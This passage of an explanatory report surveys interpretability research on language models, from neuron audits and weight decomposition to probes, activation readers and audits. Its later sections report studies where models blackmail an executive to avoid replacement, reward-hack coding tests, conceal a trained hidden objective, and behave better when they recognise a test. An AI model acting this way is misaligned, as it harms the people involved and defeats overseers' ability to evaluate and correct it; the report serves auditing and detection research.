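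The best-known unreadable neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image model that early interpretability researchers studied closely. It responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and for years it was the standard example of a network using one neuron for unrelated things. Cammarata had seen its image grid hundreds of times. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi, Cammarata describes spending a few seconds asking what single thing the images might have in common and deciding that the neuron detects a V shape.

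If this reading is right, the neuron should also respond to pointed things that are neither cats nor cars, and it does. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* mentions fox faces and V-shaped flames, and says that rounded shapes push the activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables, and says that the neuron doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The dobermann is the stronger evidence, since a neuron for animal faces should respond to it. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or outline shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

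A second piece of old evidence for superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. Superposition requires more than a neuron with several uses, because if later layers never recover the separate features, the network isn't using the overlap as storage.

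He then retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron responded to cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, the smaller versions should instead have had more neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

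That is a good experiment for telling the two explanations apart, though Cammarata judged the readability himself and InceptionV1 is an image classifier, not a language model. The essay is consistent with the superposition found in toy networks in 2022. The dispute is about how much superposition occurs in large trained models.

### Recursive generalization

Another explanation in the essay for neurons that still look mixed is what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*. During training a neuron first learns one thing and then branches out to related things, and some of those branch again. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

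Other cases looked arbitrary because the researcher had missed what the inputs shared. A neuron in a frontier language model responded mainly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. According to the essay, as quoted by thezvi, decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali both turned up words with "pr". A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until it became clear that it often responded when the word "boat" was about to come. The labelling tool had missed this pattern because it used only the preceding text.

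This method could lead people to see themes that aren't there, because a determined person can find something in common between almost any two things, and "related by a chain of small steps" is a loose standard. To guard against this, Cammarata follows neurons through training and checks that the branches grew in the way he claims, which he says holds everywhere he has looked. Another control would be to give the same judges random mixtures of texts from different neurons and see how often they find a common theme.

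### Poles, and what the audits counted

The headline figures for language models are not all counts of neurons. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the audit counted *neuron poles*. Modern models of this kind use a neuron with two inputs instead of the simple one described at the start:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the vector entering the MLP, and g and u are two learned directions. SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first factor therefore acts as a gate, and when it is open, the second factor determines whether the activation is positive or negative. The neuron then multiplies the activation by a fixed output vector w and adds the result to the residual stream, so a positive activation adds some of w and a negative one subtracts it. These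 two signs are the neuron's two poles, and different texts can activate each one.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately is sensible, since the two signs have opposite effects, but it also raises the score. If a neuron responds to one subject when positive and an unrelated one when negative, this method counts two poles with one role each, whereas an audit of whole neurons would count one neuron with two roles.

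| Audit | Model | What was assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | all 307,200 neurons, by whether GPT-4's description predicted the activations | 1.7% interpretable by the most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons, by whether each has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | poles, by whether each has one main job | about 90% one job, 7% two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

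The middle row, which comes from Hindustan Times, is the most useful because both audits of GPT-2 XL examined the same network, so newer and cleaner models can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. Sampling can't explain it either, because with 500 neurons chance would move the figure by only about four percentage points in either direction. The tools and the standard both changed. The tools now include AI agents far more capable than GPT-4. The old standard was whether a particular written description predicted a neuron's activations, and the new one is whether the neuron has one main meaning, so a neuron could easily fail the first and pass the second. The further rise from 70% to 90% may reflect a better model, the switch to poles, or both.

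Cammarata concedes much of this in a long footnote. He says the share of neurons with one job depends on the depth of the layer, on what counts as one thing, and especially on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. In samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he calls those samples relatively small. He removed the overall score from a draft, then restored it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

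### The argument over the essay

Some readers were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. A post quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, said people outside interpretability were the most enthusiastic, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, who co-authored the 2023 project, thought it was fine. Mowshowitz called the essay important but objected that nobody had shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, was hopeful but warned that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about what follows from that.

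Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made two objections, the first about definitions. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", because he thinks the essay's idea of a single meaning is too loose and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata had partly anticipated this. He thinks the exact definition of "one thing" matters much less than why several things share a neuron. If the network grouped them because it treats them as similar, a researcher can simply list the neuron's three meanings. Under superposition the grouping would be nearly arbitrary, so knowing two of the meanings would give no clue to the third. This is a fair scientific answer, but it doesn't help someone who reads "90%" as the share of neurons with a neat label.

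Nanda's other objection, as reported by Hindustan Times, was that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to show that their understanding is complete. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks, which no list of single-neuron meanings would reveal. Cammarata's reply, in effect, is that the list is only the start. Each neuron that researchers understand constrains the explanations of the neurons connected to it, as in a crossword, so he suspects that mapping the whole network may be easier than searching for one vague concept such as deception. He describes the most optimistic version of this as highly speculative, and nothing published so far tests it.

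Other critics wanted to wait for the technical paper. The essay is informal and presented as a working hypothesis, and it calls the Qwen audit preliminary. It refers readers to a companion paper for the claim that neurons are just as readable in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

### The companion paper

That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. Its main results are for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a serious open-weight model whose MLPs are divided into experts. The model is far smaller than Kimi K3, which the essay had used to support its boldest claim.

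The researchers first tested how much the weak activations matter, which Cammarata's percentages are most sensitive to. On every pass through the model, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert neurons to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. By the earlier rule of thumb for converting loss into compute, this is like training the model with 56% to 75% of the compute, depending on the exponent. The researchers call the damage "modest", which seems fair for such a drastic cut, but the weak activations do have some effect. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

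People disagree about whether two texts concern the same concept, so Tigges and colleagues next looked at the circuits around each neuron instead, meaning which earlier neurons drive it and which later parts of the model use its output. They did this for many cases where the neuron was strongly active, and clustered the results into *modes*. If a neuron responds to texts that look different but receives the same inputs and has the same effects, it has one mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

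The last set of tests covered descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on a neuron. These come closest to the 2023 standard.

- A judge model that had read the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternatives were random texts.
- In passages where the neuron was highly active, another model used the description to estimate its activation token by token. Putting these estimates in place of the real values repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, measured against a ceiling on how much could be repaired.
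- A model could write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% is the strongest evidence of these, because the test requires the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires and measures the result by its effect on the model. But it applies where the neuron is highly active, so it provides little evidence about the weaker activations that Nanda might worry about. The 95% is weaker evidence because almost any description mentioning Colorado will separate texts about Colorado from random ones.

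These results partly answer the charge of looseness because they measure how well a description predicts what a neuron does, rather than trying to settle the more arguable question of whether it has one meaning. They come from the same company as the essay, and Cammarata was one of the five researchers.

### What a neuron writes

A description of what makes a neuron fire leaves out how the neuron affects the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposed a separate test for each. Suppose a label says that a neuron represents the years 2000 to 2003. An observational test checks whether the neuron fires on those years and not on others. An interventional test gives the model a sentence such as "The year after 2001 is", replaces the neuron's activation with the one it had on a different input, and checks whether the answer changes as the label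 implies.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on 23 November from work in Anthropic's Fellows programme, concentrates on what neurons output. Its clearest example is a neuron in the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does so when the text is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and again when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect on the output is simple, although its inputs mix computer security with the New Testament. An existing automatic description, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention John. The neuron acts through its negative pole, so it adds "John" by subtracting its output vector.

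In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure measures what a neuron adds on one occasion, so a neuron that contributes unrelated concepts in different contexts would not raise it. The 1% figure can't be compared with the 90% for Qwen3-32B.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested by moving outputs from one layer to another. Like earlier researchers, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so the knowledge was still readable even though it was spread out.

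*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion post, tests neurons on practical tasks in open-weight models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had lost to trained probes in much the same way. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it. None of this required training a dictionary, so neurons can be worth trying first for these uses even if they are no better than SAE features.

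### Narrow jobs in broad patterns

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026), a preprint published a week before the companion paper, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Nordfors studied how Qwen3.8-27B represents general patterns such as the tipping point, which people recognise in ecology, politics and elsewhere. He identified one group of neurons for each pattern and another for each topic, then set one group to zero. With the tipping-point neurons set to zero, the model failed to name the pattern in a text about a collapsing ecosystem but still placed the text in ecology. With the ecology neurons set to zero, it still identified the pattern but not the topic. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero had neither effect.

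Each set held between 40,000 and 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's 1.1 million. The vast majority contributed to several patterns or topics, which Nordfors interprets as superposition.

The evidence is thin in places. He doesn't describe how he built the neuron maps, and the published demonstrations cover a handful of texts for each of four patterns. The model's answers also suggest broader damage than the scores reflect. Without its tipping-point neurons, the model called the ecology text nonsense full of invented scientific terms and gave the topic as "Ecological Nonsense", which was scored as keeping the topic.

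Even if the result holds up, it needn't conflict with Cammarata's. A neuron can have a narrow job and still take part in thousands of larger patterns. The V-shape neuron, for example, helps to recognise cats, cars and foxes. But the result does show that work remains after the neurons are labelled. A concept such as deception may well correspond to tens of thousands of readable neurons working together, and researchers would then mainly need to explain how those neurons combine.

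### Circuits made of neurons

Explaining an answer in terms of neurons requires no extra training and leaves no error term, but the explanation may have to include far more neurons than it would features. If a model with 1.1 million neurons could also work without 92.2% of its activations, about 86,000 neurons would remain for every token. By comparison, the cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used an average of 235 active features per token.

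*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the 2026 paper whose method did well on MIB, offers a way to reduce the number of neurons in a circuit. The method leaves the MLP neurons as they are and uses gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to a chosen output, such as the preference for one word over another. It then keeps only the neurons that contributed most. The resulting circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features. This was surprising because the main argument for SAEs had been that they give a sparser description.

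On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, around a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice. The researchers also repeated the Dallas question on Llama-3.1-8B and found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the answer. The two-step route that Anthropic traced through a transcoder in a closed model therefore also appears in the neurons of a much more accessible one. However, the hundred neurons in the agreement test explain only one contrast between two outputs, not the rest of the model's prediction.

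Studying neurons also leaves out attention, where several heads often share a task. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects different parts of the network to need different tools. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, and names parameter decomposition as the tool for attention.

### Taking the weights apart

*Parameter decomposition* divides up the weights themselves, where a sparse autoencoder divides up activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder imitates a layer with functions of a different form, which makes it hard to connect its explanation to the weights doing the work. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

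W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each term, or *subcomponent*, reads the input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. An extra term makes up any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

Many sums of subcomponents would reproduce W, so training needs criteria for choosing a useful one. Only a few subcomponents should be needed on any given input, and removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. Checking different combinations matters because two supposedly unneeded subcomponents might contribute +5 and −5 to some quantity. A simple test that removes both would show no change, but removing only one would shift the quantity by 5. An earlier version of the method tried random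 combinations of removals. VPD searches for the combination that changes the output most and trains the subcomponents to preserve the output under that removal.

This should also discourage feature splitting. If two subcomponents did the same job, leaving the "unneeded" one in place would double the effect and spoil the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer research language model with 67 million parameters, nearly 500 times smaller than Qwen3-32B. They report that its subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder features and split less, and that VPD achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy under standard training. A more novel finding is that attention subcomponents with recognisable functions, such as attending to the previous token, typically extended across several heads. A researcher examining one head at a time would have seen only fragments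 of them. The team also used what it had learned to edit the weights by hand, which had a predictable effect on how the model predicts emotions. They present this as a proof of concept.

The paper treats subcomponents that meet all its conditions as strong candidates for the network's real mechanisms, though it notes in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. If they do, this approach comes closer than the others to explaining the network's own computations, but it still has to be scaled to much larger networks.

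### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI has tried training models to be more readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers with nearly all their weights forced to zero. Each neuron can then connect to only a few others, which makes it harder for the network to spread a computation over many parts. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed every part the task didn't need and examined what was left.

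One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit is short enough to follow in full. An early MLP produces one signal that marks the presence of a quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

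At a fixed size, sparser weights made the models more readable but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need far more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability. A readable model built from scratch doesn't explain the models people already use. In preliminary results on small models and simple tasks, the team linked a sparse model to an ordinary one so that a change in the first produces the corresponding change in the second.

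## What can developers read from a frontier model's activations, and what do they use it for?

Feature dictionaries, neuron labels and weight decompositions all split a model into parts. Developers can also leave the model whole and describe what a single activation contains in readable statements, for example that the user's first language is Russian or that the conversation is a test. Anthropic has used these statements in audits of new Claude models, mostly to suggest explanations that its researchers then checked by other means. The statements have revealed things missing from the transcripts, but they also include false claims, stated confidently, and on some tasks a simpler method worked just as well.

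### Probes and steering vectors

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect texts that have some property and texts that lack it, save an activation x from each, and train a direction w and an offset b so that

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

is near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second. A steering vector often needs no training at all: the difference between the two groups' average activations, which AxBench tested, will do. The same direction can also serve as a probe.

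Researchers check a probe on labelled texts that were not in its training data, but this can miss a confusion built into the labels. If every deceptive example comes from role-play and every honest one from ordinary chat, a probe that only detects role-play will score perfectly, even on new texts from the same sources. Google DeepMind's probe for harmful intent passed a harder test on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A useful check for a steering vector is whether a random vector of the same length changes the output less. Even a vector that passes this check may only be making certain words more likely.

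### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues applied this recipe to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model when they studied it, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so they also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

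The vectors responded to matching passages in a large collection of other documents, and to prompts that implied an emotion without naming it. In one test, the researchers changed only the dose in a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain. The vector readings shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous, so the vectors weren't just responding to particular words.

Next they tested for effects on behaviour by having the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and giving each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. An activity's "blissful" reading correlated with its score at 0.71. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, enough to raise its chance of being chosen over an equally rated activity from 50% to about 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points.

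The results that drew the most attention concern misbehaviour. In one test, Claude plays Alex, a company's email assistant, who learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge, Kyle, is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it never blackmailed Kyle. In another test, the model had to write a function that sums a list faster than Python realistically can, and it could pass only by exploiting a pattern in the test lists. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. A steering strength of 0.05 means adding a vector 5% as long as the layer's average activation.

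| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmailed Kyle | Cheated on the list-sum task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The rate of reward hacking on seven impossible coding tasks rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to +0.1. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so this increase was not simply an effect of disturbing the model or of unpleasant emotions in general.

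In Sofroniew and colleagues' example of a steered model cheating, the written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so a reader of the transcript would see the cheating but not what had made it more likely. But the researchers had supplied that cause themselves by steering the model. The evidence from unsteered runs is thinner. "Desperate" activation rose as the model kept failing the coding tests, and it was higher on the variants of the blackmail prompt that produced more blackmail, but there were only six variants.

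The probes are also easy to misread as measures of Claude's own state. They respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the text, no matter whose it is. In the blackmail scenario, one of the sharpest rises in "desperate" came on an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep his secret. The researchers stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

The "desperate" vector may also capture urgency. Stories about desperate people tend to involve debts and deadlines, and the words the vector promotes most include "urgent" and "bankrupt". Some of its effect could come from urgency in a scenario where the model has minutes to act. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a separate study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tries to avoid this kind of confusion by using input texts with no emotion words and varying only the emotion the model is asked to express. Stanford's Luo Lab was more favourable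 and thought the Anthropic experiments pointed to a useful kind of "psychiatric monitoring and intervention" for language models, though it called it debatable whether the experiments teach us anything about brains.

### Activation oracles

A probe tests for one property, chosen in advance. An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question in plain language, and writes an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested these oracles on problems far from their training data. In one example, they used a model fine-tuned to play Taboo by hinting at the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word from the activations alone.

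The standard training mixture combines conversations with questions about them, yes-or-no classification tasks, and prediction of the text before or after a run of activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more kinds of data kept improving the oracles.

Developers can check an oracle's answer when the secret was planted, but in real use nobody knows the right answer. Even when the answer is correct, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns, the oracle may have reconstructed the surrounding text from an activation and answered from that text. Developers would then learn no more from it than from reading the transcript. The paper also finds faults in two parts of the training mixture, and partly fixes them with better conversations and with activations from several layers and tokens at once.

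The question itself can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a user is Russian can make a plausible guess without using the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for oracles trained on Claude Opus 4.6, simply rewording a question changed scores by as much as 10%. One oracle made up a story about memorable brand names when asked why the model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks as it did. The oracles' training recipe was minimal, which probably made both problems worse.

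### Natural language autoencoders

The main proposal of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does away with the question. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, both built from the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes one activation h and writes a few short paragraphs z about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises

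loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. Nobody has to label the training data, so a description can mention things that no researcher thought to ask about.

The loss does not reward descriptions for being true or readable. In early runs that began from plain copies of the model, some verbalisers' text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The team therefore first fine-tuned both halves of the NLA on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. The researchers acknowledge that this is a leading prompt. An NLA's fluent descriptions of what a model suspects or intends are therefore partly based on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses.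 Fine-tuning on the summaries alone brought reconstruction to 30–40% of the variance at the chosen layer, and later training raised it to 60–80%.

Translating a description into French or shuffling its points made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the two halves aren't using a private code. On five tests with known answers, descriptions also became more informative during training, though some gains were slight. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%.

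False statements remained common throughout. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that does not appear in it. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim that recurred on neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. But the researchers could measure this only for claims about the input text. Auditors want an NLA for its claims about what the model expects or plans, which can't be checked against that text.

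Interventions provide limited evidence that the descriptions are accurate. To repeat the earlier rhyming experiment, the researchers took the description of the activations at the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the outputs. The next line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had captured something the model uses. However, the edit did not produce a coherent new plan, and one line ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

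The subtitle of Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is a stronger claim than these tests support. The verbaliser is a large language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which sentence.

### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a much simpler reader. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how a tiny change to a middle-layer activation would change the model's final vectors, at that token and at every later one. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts, and used the average, J, in place of all the remaining layers:

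J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(middle)

word scores = unembedding × rescaled (J × h(middle))

The result, called the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Averaging matters because a result from a single prompt would mix this general tendency with effects specific to that prompt. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the unembedding directly to the middle-layer activation.

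The lists often contain words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. When they gave it fabricated search results, the list included "fake" and "injection".

Only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at once. The *J-space* is the set of activations formed by combining that few directions, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Yet changing this small part can change the model's answers. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, and it settled on soccer. They then swapped the activation's "soccer" and "rugby" components without changing the rest, and the model answered that it had been thinking of rugby.

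They then tested whether the effect depended on the J-space or whether swapping any representation of rugby would have the same effect. They split each concept's usual representation into the part inside the J-space, which held 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from re-entering the J-space at later layers, its effect fell to zero.

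Here 7% of the variance accounted for nearly all of the effect, which supports the earlier caution about explained variance. But the J-lens reveals little about most of what the model does, including how it produces fluent speech. Anthropic's own summary reports that when researchers kept Claude from using its J-space, it still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

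Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried to repeat parts of it on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he says he is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. In his replication, swapping a word had only a weak effect on what Qwen reported. The experiments on several languages and on typos worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

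His most instructive check was on two-step facts. If a model gets from champagne to Paris by way of France, then swapping "France" for another country in the middle layers should change the answer. It did in Qwen, but swapping "Paris" directly worked better. The directions for a country and its capital may be similar, in which case the swap is weak evidence of an intermediate step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step had clearly worked better than swapping the answer, which counts against that explanation there.

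Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and to produce many false positives. It can show only concepts that fit in a single token, and a word such as "reward" has several meanings. The logit lens is also a strong baseline. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens that considered only the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from including later tokens.

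The other commentators mainly discuss the analogy with the "global workspace", a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the result a landmark but note that transformers largely lack the recurrent activity that sustains the brain's workspace. Patrick Butlin and his co-authors point out that the paper doesn't show separate modules for a workspace to connect. Neither objection affects whether the word lists are useful to an auditor. Hugging Face's *J-Space* says that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

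### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a deliberately hidden problem in a model. They trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. In a model of the same kind, Lindsey and colleagues later traced a feature for reward-model flaws.

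Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. Access clearly mattered, but the result can't show how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams could also search the data that had given the model its objective.

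Later work with AI agents as auditors separates the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a study by Bricken and colleagues in which agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents and failed with one trained on other text. The first autoencoder may have done little more than help the agents find the incriminating documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text only, and gave different combinations of tools to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits were documented reward-model biases.

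Agents with an NLA could do this with no training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder found features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not one for the idea that linked them, and it didn't reliably help.

Agents didn't need an NLA when they could search the pretraining documents. Those given only this much simpler tool usually looked up "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. Adding the NLA didn't help, and the researchers say it was almost a distraction. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but agents could use them to find the reason behind a habit that ordinary conversation had already exposed.

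The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The researchers could choose a better layer because earlier work had located the relevant feature, but someone auditing a new model would have no such guide. Nanda was impressed that the J-lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model of this kind, but he warned that training a model on a narrow subject can cause it to represent that subject all the time, which makes the secret easier to find than a real one would be.

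### Does the model know that it is in a test?

A safety test measures little if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Developers can spot this in transcripts when the model's output mentions being tested. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes how researchers also investigated this by suppressing internal representations connected with recognising an evaluation. When they did, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%.

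The transcripts had shown only the 0% rate of misbehaviour. The intervention showed that this rate depended partly on the model recognising the test. The 8% rate can't be assumed to hold for Sonnet 4.5 in ordinary use, because the test scenarios are extreme and steering makes the model slightly different from the one customers use.

Such results may also have a more mundane explanation, which Nanda raised about a similar experiment with the J-lens. Suppressing the idea of a test also makes the model less likely to write in its reasoning that it is being tested, and writing this strongly affects what it does next. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because the unsteered model didn't blackmail anyone even in runs where it never mentioned a test.

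Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for unspoken recognition of being tested in Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description for each token, and flagged the transcript if a grading model found that any description referred to being tested. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The method flagged 4% of ordinary Claude Code sessions, which served as a control. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, none of the model's responses stated that it was in a test.

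Because a transcript is flagged if any one of 50 token descriptions mentions a test, the measure is sensitive to small errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by chance. The weaker results could therefore be noise, and the researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. The measure can also miss cases. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 openly said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long.

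The measure moved as expected when they changed what the model was likely to believe. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure, and steering it away lowered it. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise. The rewriting experiment suggests that more realistic tests would be a simple remedy.

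Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would also be simpler, but the researchers prefer NLAs because being asked can lead the model to reason afresh about the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model might lie. They add that linear probes might also work.

### Audits before release

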